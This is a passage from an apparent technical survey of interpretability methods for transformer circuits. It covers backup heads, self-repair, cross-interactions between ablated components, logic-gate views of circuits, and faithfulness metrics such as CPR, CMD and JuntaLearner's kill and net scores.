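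Neither paper reports how often total compensation exceeds the loss. The closest figure comes from Rushing and Nanda, who remark that their 30% average might mean that rescaling alone outweighs the direct effect in 30% of cases. That is the highest share consistent with the average, because it requires the percentage to be zero on all the other tokens. The true share for rescaling could be much lower, and it excludes compensation by heads and neurons.

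### Why later components compensate

Wang and colleagues suggest that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues rule this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout, though it could still have contributed in GPT-2. They speculate that training itself might occasionally damage components, which would reward a network for tolerating it.

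Rushing and Nanda discuss a different idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a rough guess at the next token held in the residual stream. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job, so self-repair doesn't require a head that developed as a backup during training.

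Some of their evidence supports this. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that writes less when its own output is already in its input. But they observed that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to get repaired.

Compensation can also be a side effect of corrections that happen in every run. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.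 The pattern was absent early in training and appeared gradually.

When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove some of that correction, which would look like compensation. This can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit, because GPT-2 was one of the two model families that didn't show this pattern.

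### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Philosophers of causation have long discussed cases where removing a cause leaves the effect in place. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two versions of a standard example to neural networks.

In the first, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit and shatter it at the same moment. This is a case of overdetermination, because either rock alone would have broken the bottle. Removing one throw at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

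In the second case, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's hits nothing. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. This is preemption, and Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples.

Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the first cause in a case of preemption but miss the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, ablating the first component leaves the outcome unchanged, just as Billy's rock still breaks the bottle if Suzy doesn't throw hers, so ablation identifies neither component.

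In preemption, the backup's output changes when the first component fails, whereas in overdetermination both components are already active and neither needs to change. For example, suppose two neurons each add 1 to a quantity that a later layer caps at 1. Removing either neuron leaves the capped value at 1, and removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by ablating one component while freezing the other at its clean output. Freezing prevents the repair in preemption but makes no difference in overdetermination.

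Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though redundancy is common. The effects of components with the same function often add together, in which case ablating one component at a time can detect each of them.

Mueller recommends combining noising with denoising to miss fewer causes. This works for name mover 9.9, which has a small noising effect but the largest denoising effect of any head. It is less useful for backups, because denoising inserts a component's output from the clean prompt, and a backup that is inactive on that prompt contributes little. Backup head 10.2 has a denoising effect of only about +0.12, although its noising effect rises to +0.31 when the name movers are disabled.

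### Conditional co-ablation

If a backup becomes important only after another component fails, a researcher can look for it by causing that failure. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a score. The researcher first chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers, and then tests every other head:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and record how much every logit changes.
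2. Ablate the primary set and record the logits again.
3. Ablate the head together with the primary set and record how much the logits change compared with step 2.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

score = size of the head's effect without the primary set − size of its effect in the intact model

The "size" is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the clean run. An equal shift in every logit therefore has zero size, and changes to improbable tokens contribute little. A head that is equally important in both conditions also scores zero. The method needs two measurements per head plus two shared ones, regardless of how many combinations are possible within the primary set.

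The score uses squared changes, so it does not show whether the head helps or harms. This matters for backup head 11.2, which starts to help once a researcher noises the name movers, even though the size of its effect, measured by the average logit difference, falls from 0.36 to 0.24.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on single components in the intact model can fail to reveal a backup. Their proof constructs a model with two candidate components, b and n:

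output = baseline + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is the change in the logits that produces the behavior. The primary set supplies q, which is 1 when the set is present and 0 when it is gone. Both candidates have an activation of 1, but n does not appear in the formula.

When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating b has no effect and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n, so the two components have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects. Any score based on these measurements must be the same for both. When q is 0, the bracket equals b. The output is still unchanged while b is active, but ablating b now removes the behavior, while ablating n still does nothing.

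The proof shows that such a case is possible, not that it is typical, and it does not cover methods that examine a component's weights or ablate several components together. The IOI backups are also partly active in the intact model. Gong and colleagues measured the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference as +0.57 before any ablation and +1.68 after ablating the name movers. The total logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

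Gong and colleagues tested whether their score could pick out the eight backup heads from the 141 heads outside the primary set. They report the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best intact-model score (AtP* with GradDrop) | 0.665 |
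| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The gain depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues tried 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and for the damage their removal caused. When they used each of these as the primary set, the average fell to 0.40. Normalization did not cause the gain, since the result rose to 0.983 when they held the normalization scales at their clean values.

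However, the comparison favors their method. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their direct effect after ablating the name movers, so a score that repeats this ablation has an advantage over one that does not.

A freezing experiment provides more independent evidence. After ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model, so these heads could not respond to the ablation. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight documented backups and 0.27, with a wide margin of error, when they froze eight random heads. The top-scoring heads evidently do a substantial part of the repair.

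They also tested whether adding these heads makes a circuit behave more like the whole model. They ablated every head outside the circuit, removed the name movers, and measured how far the logit difference fell. Incompleteness is the gap between this fall and the fall in the full model. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit, and 0.24 after they added the eight top-scoring heads. Adding the heads that had the largest effects after the name movers were removed reduced the gap further, to 0.18, although freezing those heads caused a loss of only 0.03. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the actual backups.

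Evidence from other mechanisms and models is more limited. In 11 of 12 further tests on four kinds of head, the score agreed with the repair that freezing revealed, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues then applied the method to induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. Adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, and better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in five.

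### Pinning later components

Freezing can also show how much a component contributed before the backups responded. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues call later components "witnesses" when a researcher freezes them at their values from the original run. The term comes from research on actual causation, the study of what caused a particular event. In the bottle example, the researcher holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit anything. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause again.

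For noising, the witnesses W keep their clean values while the component M takes its corrupted one:

pinned noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'), W(a))

A researcher rarely knows in advance which components will compensate, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices of witnesses. They compared the name movers and the backups as groups:

| Group | Ordinary noising effect | Effect with witnesses |
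|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

In ordinary noising, the backups appear to matter about five times as much as the name movers they back up. With pinning, the name movers matter more. The responses of later heads, including any reduction in the harm done by the negative name movers, hide most of the name movers' contribution in ordinary noising. When the backups are noised, these responses on balance make the loss slightly larger.

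Pinning later components blocks their normal responses to earlier components as well as self-repair. An S-inhibition head helps by changing where the name movers attend, so pinning the name movers would hide most of its effect. The pinned effect is therefore a better measure for components that write the answer directly than for those that pass information to other heads.

Results from circuit discovery reflect this trade-off. Vaidyanathan and colleagues included pinning as an option in JuntaLearner, their circuit-finding method. Pinning every eligible head made the circuits worse on all three quality measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to the task but worse on the other two measures.

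### Negative interactions without a backup role

A head's mediated interaction might seem an easier way to find backups. If a head does little while the name movers work and more when they don't, its effect should be smaller with a clean bypass than with a corrupted one, which makes the interaction negative. Four of the eight labeled backups behave like name movers, and all four have negative interactions.

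In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this interpretation by noising the name movers and measuring the backups again.

| Backup head | Mediated interaction | Change in noising effect after noising the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.10 | Negative | At most 0.02 in size |
| 10.2 | −0.07 | +0.26 (from +0.05 to +0.31) |
| 11.2 | +0.002 | +0.60 (from −0.36 to +0.24) |

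Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have the expected negative interaction but barely respond to the loss of the name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 respond clearly, although their interactions are close to zero. Two other backups, 10.6 and 11.9, respond more weakly, with changes of +0.10 and +0.07.

Head 9.0 can't receive anything the name movers write, because 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer and 10.0 is in the next one. Its output therefore can't change when they are ablated. It could still qualify as a backup under Wang and colleagues' definition, which required a large enough direct effect after the ablation but not an increase in that effect. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 do receive the output of the two name movers in layer 9, yet their effects stay about the same. All three heads may be weaker name movers that work alongside the main ones.

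Their negative interactions must then have another source, possibly copy suppression. On the clean prompt, the negative name movers can attend to "Mary" and counteract part of what these heads write. The corrupted prompts contain other names, so the negative name movers usually have no "Mary" to attend to and counteract less of the heads' output. This would make these heads' effects smaller in the clean run even if no head acted as a backup for another.

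## Why the effects of several components do not add up

Noising all three name movers raises the noising effect of backup head 11.2 by 0.60. This change is a cross-interaction, the difference between the joint effect of several components and the sum of their separate effects. Researchers usually score components one at a time, then use the scores to select a circuit and test it by patching many components at once. Because of cross-interactions, the individual scores can fail to predict the result of that test.

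### Two components

Let Y(∅) be the outcome of the clean run with nothing patched, Y(A) the outcome after noising component A, and Y(AB) the outcome after noising both A and B. The joint effect minus the two separate effects is:

cross-interaction = [Y(∅) − Y(AB)] − [Y(∅) − Y(A)] − [Y(∅) − Y(B)] = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(AB) − Y(∅)

Grouping the terms differently gives:

cross-interaction = [Y(A) − Y(AB)] − [Y(∅) − Y(B)]

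The interaction between A and B is the effect of noising B in a model where A already has its corrupted value, minus the effect of noising B in the intact model. Swapping A and B gives the same number, so the interaction is a property of the pair. If it is positive, each component matters more once the other has been noised, and if it is negative, each matters less.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a positive cross-interaction in the Greater-Than task. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so almost any ending is possible. The outcome is the average logit of the endings above 32 minus that of the endings up to 32. The researchers ablated an MLP layer by replacing its output with its average over the corrupted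 prompts.

| Ablated layers | Fall in the outcome |
|---|---|
| MLP1 | 0.374 |
| MLP2 | 0.517 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | 1.107 |

The separate effects of ablating MLP1 and MLP2 sum to 0.891, but ablating both has an effect of 1.107, so the cross-interaction is +0.216. Ablating MLP2 has an effect of 0.517 in the intact model and 0.733 when MLP1 is also ablated. The interaction is similar, +0.194, when each layer's output is replaced with its output on the matching corrupted prompt instead of the average.

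Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who first described this circuit, thought of the early MLP layers as a chain in which each layer relies on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. In a pure chain, ablating an early layer already removes the later layers' input, so ablating a later layer as well adds less damage than it would alone, and the cross-interaction is negative. The values for MLP0 with each of the next three layers fit this pattern, at −0.29 to −0.39. But MLP2 has positive cross-interactions with both MLP1 and MLP3, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret as overlap in what the layers do.

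The IOI circuit has many negative cross-interactions. All 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head have one. The largest is between induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 8.6. Noising them separately lowers the logit difference by 1.08 and 1.21, but noising both lowers it by only 1.79, 0.50 less than the sum.

### Larger sets

Pairs are not enough to explain the joint effect of a larger set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general decomposition:

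joint noising effect = sum of the separate noising effects + sum of the cross-interactions of all subsets with two or more members

For a subset T, the cross-interaction is:

cross-interaction(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T

Here |T| and |R| are the numbers of components in the two sets, and R can be empty or equal to T. For two components, this gives the formula above. For three, it equals the joint effect of all three, minus the joint effects of the three pairs, plus the three separate effects. This is the part of the joint effect that remains after accounting for each component and each pair.

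The proof is a counting argument. For a single component, the formula gives the ordinary noising effect, so the claim is that the terms for all non-empty subsets sum to the joint effect. An outcome Y(R) with some but not all components noised appears once in the term of every subset that contains R, with a sign that alternates with the subset's size. If k components are outside R, these signs add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is 0. Every intermediate outcome cancels, leaving only the outcomes with nothing noised and with everything noised, whose difference is the joint effect.

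A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions:

| Components | Cross-interactions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,013 |
| 26 (the IOI circuit) | 67,108,837 |
| 144 (all heads in GPT-2 small) | About 2 × 10⁴³ |

Nobody can measure all of these interaction terms for a real model, and measuring only the pairs can miss the important ones. Suppose any one of three components is enough to produce a behavior. Noising one or two of them has no effect, so every separate effect and every pairwise cross-interaction is zero. Noising all three removes the behavior, so the three-way term accounts for the whole effect.

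Treating a group of heads as one component, as in the experiments with the name movers, takes less computation. The cross-interaction between a head and a group combines all the terms that link the head to any members of the group. It can differ from the head's cross-interaction with the group's strongest member alone. Backup head 10.10 has a cross-interaction of +0.050 with name mover 9.9 alone but −0.015 with all three name movers, so the remaining terms must sum to about −0.065.

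### AND, OR and additive combinations

Heimersheim and Nanda explain some disagreements between noising and denoising by comparing components to logic gates. Suppose an outcome depends on only two components, A and B. In an AND combination, both must have their clean values. In an OR combination, either one is enough. In an additive combination, each contributes independently.

| A | B | AND | OR | Additive |
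|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row and denoising from the bottom row. The effects are the same for A and B:

| Combination | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Cross-interaction | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
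| OR | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Noising one component at a time detects both parts of an AND combination but neither part of an OR combination. Denoising does the reverse. Both methods detect additive components.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate AND with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising detects the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising detects only the neuron, because restoring the head's output doesn't help while "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring the neuron's output works without restoring anything before it.

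The last two columns of the table are easy to confuse. Cross-interaction and mediated interaction (the noising effect minus the denoising effect) are calculated here from the same four outcomes but have opposite signs. The mediated interaction measures how A's effect changes when its bypass goes from corrupted to clean, while the cross-interaction measures how A's effect changes when B goes from clean to corrupted. With only two components, B is the whole bypass, so the two measure the same change in opposite directions. A redundant pair therefore has a negative mediated interaction and a positive cross-interaction.

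In a full model, the bypass contains much more than B, so the signs need not be opposite. For example, negative name mover 10.7 has a positive mediated interaction (+0.365) and a positive cross-interaction with S-inhibition head 8.6 (+0.630).

Suppose A and B form a chain, where A's output goes only to B and only B affects the outcome. Noising either one or both removes the behavior, so the cross-interaction is −1, as with AND. But denoising either one restores the behavior. This works for A because B recomputes its output from A's clean value. Both mediated interactions are therefore zero. So we can't tell from a negative cross-interaction alone whether two components supply separate requirements or are successive steps in one process.

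### Finding gates in a circuit

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for finding circuits based on these three combinations. The method applies them to connections between components instead of whole components. A gate consists of a receiving component and the connections that lead into it, and its type is AND, OR or ADDER, the paper's name for an additive gate.

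Simple nonlinear functions can produce all three. In their toy model, two attention heads each output 1, and a later function m acts on the sum x. ReLU is a standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- **AND:** m(x) = ReLU(x − 1) gives 1 only if both heads are active.
- **OR:** m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives 1 if at least one head is active.
- **ADDER:** m(x) = ReLU(x) passes on the sum. For this case, they raise the second head's output to 1.5, so the result is 2.5 with both heads, 1 or 1.5 with one, and 0 with neither.

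The connections a circuit must include depend on its gate types. A circuit that reproduces a behavior on its own needs every connection of its AND and ADDER gates, but only one connection of each OR gate. A circuit whose removal destroys the behavior needs every connection of its OR and ADDER gates, but only one connection of each AND gate. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behavior well while leaving complete backups in the rest of the model.

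Chen and colleagues examined three kinds of search method. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all other connections keep their clean values, so with noising it misses both connections of an OR gate. ACDC removes connections one after another and does not restore them. It removes the first OR connection as unimportant, which makes the second essential, so it keeps the second. Which one it keeps depends on the search order. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep, and the OR connection it keeps depends on the starting values.

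Chen and colleagues address this by running each method with both noising and denoising. They label connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. The two searches must be equally strict, because a larger noising circuit would contain extra ADDER connections that the method would mislabel as AND. The researchers therefore give both circuits the same number of connections.

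They tested the combination in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing noising circuits of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections found by Edge Pruning, the combined method lowered the average number of differences between two circuits by 89.6.

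The combined circuits were not clearly better at reproducing the behavior, except when the search method was EAP. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. The result agrees with their theory, since one connection from each OR gate is enough to reproduce the behavior.

They also compared the labels with the known roles of heads in the IOI circuit. AND gates mostly combined heads with different roles, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. OR gates mostly combined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. This pattern is better evidence for the labels than the low damage from removing a single OR connection, which largely follows from how the method selects those connections. The gate proportions are less informative because they depend on the search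 method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of connection, while EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR connections.

### Harm that depends on another component

The three gates do not cover components that work against each other, because in all three truth tables, giving a component its clean value either helps or does nothing. Giving a negative name mover its clean value hurts, by an amount that depends on other heads.

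Suppose component S adds 1 to the outcome, and component N subtracts 0.5, but only when S is active.

| Run | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing noised | 0.5 |
| N noised | 1 |
| S noised | 0 |
| Both noised | 0 |

The noising effects are +0.5 for S and −0.5 for N, and the joint effect is +0.5, so the cross-interaction is +0.5. It is positive because noising S removes the contribution that N was suppressing, so noising N no longer improves performance. The sign is the same as in an OR gate, even though N is not a backup for S.

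All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions for this kind of reason. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use these pairs to argue against reading every interaction as AND or OR. The induction heads, like the negative name movers, have positive mediated interactions, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads are negative. Only the induction heads' cross-interactions fit the AND/OR reading.

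Chen and colleagues' classification would probably also miss the difference, because it measures how much the model's output distribution changes, not whether the change helps or harms. Head 11.10 has almost the same negative effect under noising and denoising, so the classification would label its connection to the output ADDER, as it would for a head that helps.

### Knocking out the whole circuit

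Groups of heads can interact more strongly than pairs. Noising all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, which is less than the 4.75 from noising only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate a cross-interaction of −2.52 between the circuit and the other 118 heads.

Noising the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already noised. The heads outside the circuit therefore push toward the correct name when the circuit works and toward the wrong name when it doesn't. The increase is not just an effect of averaging, since noising everything lowered the logit difference less than noising the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

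The result seems less strange given that noising every head should make the model neutral between "Mary" and "John", which is not the worst possible outcome. Only attention heads move information between positions, and the last word is the same in both prompts. If every head has its corrupted value, the last position receives exactly what it receives in the corrupted run, and the model produces the corrupted prompt's output. That prompt normally contains neither name, so the logit difference between them should be near zero.

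Noising only the circuit lowers the outcome by about another 1.1, so the model favors "John". The heads outside the circuit still process the clean prompt, where "John" occurs twice. Some of these heads may copy names without distinguishing the subject from the indirect object, which would favor the repeated name.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found a related pattern when removing connections instead of heads. They compared the damage from removing a published circuit with the damage from removing increasingly large random sets of connections. For both IOI and Greater-Than, removing every connection in the model did less damage than removing only the circuit.

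This happened when they used values from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced the connections with zeros. With zeros, the larger the random removal, the more damage it did relative to removing the circuit. This difference would make sense if replacing every connection's value with its value from a corrupted prompt reproduces an ordinary run on that prompt, while zeros leave the model without any normal input. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

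### Faithfulness above 100%

The usual test of a circuit asks how well it reproduces the model's behavior when a researcher ablates everything else. This property is called faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as:

faithfulness = (circuit's outcome − outcome with everything ablated) / (full model's outcome − outcome with everything ablated)

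A faithfulness score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a score of 1 (100%) means it has the same average outcome as the full model. For the IOI circuit, noising all heads lowers the average outcome by 3.68 and noising only the heads outside the circuit lowers it by 1.44, so the circuit's faithfulness is (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68, or 61%.

The numerator depends on the joint effect of all the components outside the circuit, so interactions among them affect the score even if the researcher measured each component's separate effect exactly. When Shi and colleagues gradually removed connections from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness rose at some points and fell at others. They attribute this to complex mechanisms such as the negative name movers.

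Faithfulness scores can exceed 100% even when components don't interact. Suppose three helpful components each add 2 to the outcome, and one suppressor subtracts 3. The full model's outcome is 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3. A circuit with two helpers has a faithfulness of 4/3, or 133%, and a circuit with all three helpers has 200%. Only adding the suppressor brings the score back to 100%.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a researcher who finds about half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can seem to have recovered a behavior completely. They call this an unsolved problem. One partial remedy is to measure the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's full output distributions. This penalizes deviations in either direction, but it also counts differences unrelated to the task.

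Mueller and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores have served two different goals. Some researchers look for components that improve performance, while others look for every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. MIB therefore has two summary scores. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of a method's circuit when it contains a fraction k of the model's connections:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

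Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1, and MIB approximates them from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100%. A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, so overshoot improves the score. A lower integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is better, so overshoot worsens the score as much as an equal shortfall does.

The four-component example shows how they can disagree. The last two columns roughly approximate CPR and CMD with simple averages over the four circuit sizes.

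| Order in which components enter the circuit | Faithfulness at each size | Rough CPR | Rough CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three helpers, then the suppressor | 67%, 133%, 200%, 100% | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| Two helpers, the suppressor, the last helper | 67%, 133%, 33%, 100% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| The suppressor, then three helpers | −100%, −33%, 33%, 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first order scores best on CPR and the second scores best on CMD. The third order ranks components by the size of their effects, so it correctly identifies the suppressor as the strongest component, but it scores worst on both measures. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes this limitation of CMD: the score can get worse when a method finds important negative components, because including them in the circuit can lower faithfulness.

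*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used these scores, recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well and CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behavior. A researcher studying suppression would therefore usually choose CMD, but would still need to check which negative components the circuit contains.

MIB's results also suggest that exact scores for single connections are not enough to find a good circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact activation patching had the best CMD, at 0.02. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it scored 0.49, compared with 0.72 for random circuits and 0.01 for the best gradient-based approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the separate effects of connections may not predict the effect of ablating many of them together. But they also used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may have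 hurt its score, and a method that considers many connections at once was not the best overall either.

### Learning from sets of components

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan et al., October 2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which scores sets of components during the search itself. Trying every set is impossible, so the method learns which sets are worth testing. In the main experiments, the candidates are attention heads, and each has an adjustable number that controls how likely it is to be included in a set.

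1. Add random noise to every head's number and select the k heads with the highest totals. Repeat this to draw several sets.
2. Noise each set and measure the joint effect on the same prompt pairs.
3. Adjust the numbers so that sets with larger effects become more likely.
4. Reduce k as training continues.

For GPT-2 small, the default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when a researcher noises several heads together, and smaller sets help identify the heads responsible.

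Selecting the top k heads is an all-or-nothing choice, so the method uses a smooth approximation to calculate gradients. It ranks the heads by their gradients over the whole training run rather than by their final values, because the training algorithm rescales each head's updates, which hides differences in effect size. It also limits the influence of any single step, since a head may get a large gradient just because of the other heads in its set. One run ranks every head, so a researcher can take a circuit of any size from the ranking.

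#### Kill and net

Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two measures to faithfulness. "Kill" is the damage from noising the circuit, as a fraction of the damage from noising every candidate:

kill = (full model's outcome − outcome with the circuit noised) / (full model's outcome − outcome with everything noised)

For the documented IOI circuit, this is 4.75 / 3.68, or 129%, although its faithfulness is only 61%. In an additive model, the two percentages would be equal. Their difference comes entirely from the interaction between the circuit and the remaining heads:

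faithfulness − kill = cross-interaction between the circuit and the rest / effect of noising everything

For IOI, this is −2.52 / 3.68, or about −68 percentage points.

A high kill score may only mean that the circuit contains heads the model needs for many tasks. "Net" subtracts this collateral damage:

net = kill on the target task, capped at 1 − average kill on the other tasks, with negative values counted as 0

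If noising a circuit removes 90% of the target behavior and an average of 10% of the others, its net score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. On Qwen3-1.7B, a gradient-based method matched the best kill scores on four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. Its top-ranked heads were often the same from task to task.

#### Comparison with exact patching

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks each. Their summary score averages a measure over circuit sizes and gives small circuits more weight. It caps each value at 1, so overshoot counts the same as a value of exactly 1. "Signed" methods rank heads from the most helpful to the most harmful.

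| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact noising of single heads, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Exact noising of single heads, by size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

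With one setting per model, JuntaLearner's averages are almost the same as those of exact single-head noising. The tuned results are higher, but they use the configuration that gave the best reported score for each task and measure. Ranking exact effects by magnitude lowers all three averages, as one would expect if suppressors then enter the circuit early.

The most direct test of whether sets help compares JuntaLearner with a version that trains on single heads throughout. Training on shrinking sets gave better predicted kill, faithfulness and net scores in all three models. But these predictions come from a statistical model fitted to the training runs, and each of the nine differences was smaller than one standard deviation of its estimate, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

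JuntaLearner tends to save more time on large models. Exact noising needs a separate run for each head and prompt pair, so its running time grows with the number of heads, while JuntaLearner's depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompt pairs. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes and exact noising took 97. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than exact noising.

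Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), another learned method, on 12 combinations of models and tasks from MIB. MAttr trains by patching everything outside the circuit, as in the faithfulness test, while JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself, as in the kill test. JuntaLearner had better total kill and net scores. The sum of 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, out of a possible 12. MAttr had a higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but also because its faithfulness rose earlier as the circuits grew.

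The main experiments cover only attention heads, and the MIB comparison uses a single untuned run for each combination. JuntaLearner also ranks components without identifying how they interact, so two heads near the top could be backups for each other, steps in a chain or independent contributors. Because training favors sets whose removal harms the behavior, a strong suppressor such as head 10.7 will tend to rank low. To find out how particular heads interact, a researcher still has to noise them separately and together, or search for backups with a method such as conditional co-ablation.

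## Reversals caused by the prompts, the replacement values or the metric

Suppression, effect modification and self-repair are properties of the model. But a component's effect can also change sign or rank when the researcher changes only the prompts, the replacement values or the metric.

### The corrupted prompt

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads twice, by average noising effect and by average denoising effect. They compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

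| Task | Model | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The names are swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | One pronoun changes | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |
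| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.15 |

For IOI in GPT-2 small, changing only the corrupted prompt lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the similarity of the prompts, which, according to their curvature bound, keeps interactions small.

Symmetry probably contributes too. Swapping the names turns one IOI sentence into another with the opposite answer. Suppose a head has a noising effect of 2 and a denoising effect of 0.5 on one such pair. If the dataset also contains the pair in reverse, the two patched runs exchange roles, so the noising effect is 0.5 and the denoising effect is 2. Both averages are then 1.25. In a balanced set of swapped pairs, the two averages must agree apart from sampling error, even if every pair has a large interaction. The gender bias prompts also differ by only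 one word, yet their correlation is 0.603, which suggests that similar wording is not enough to make the two effects agree.

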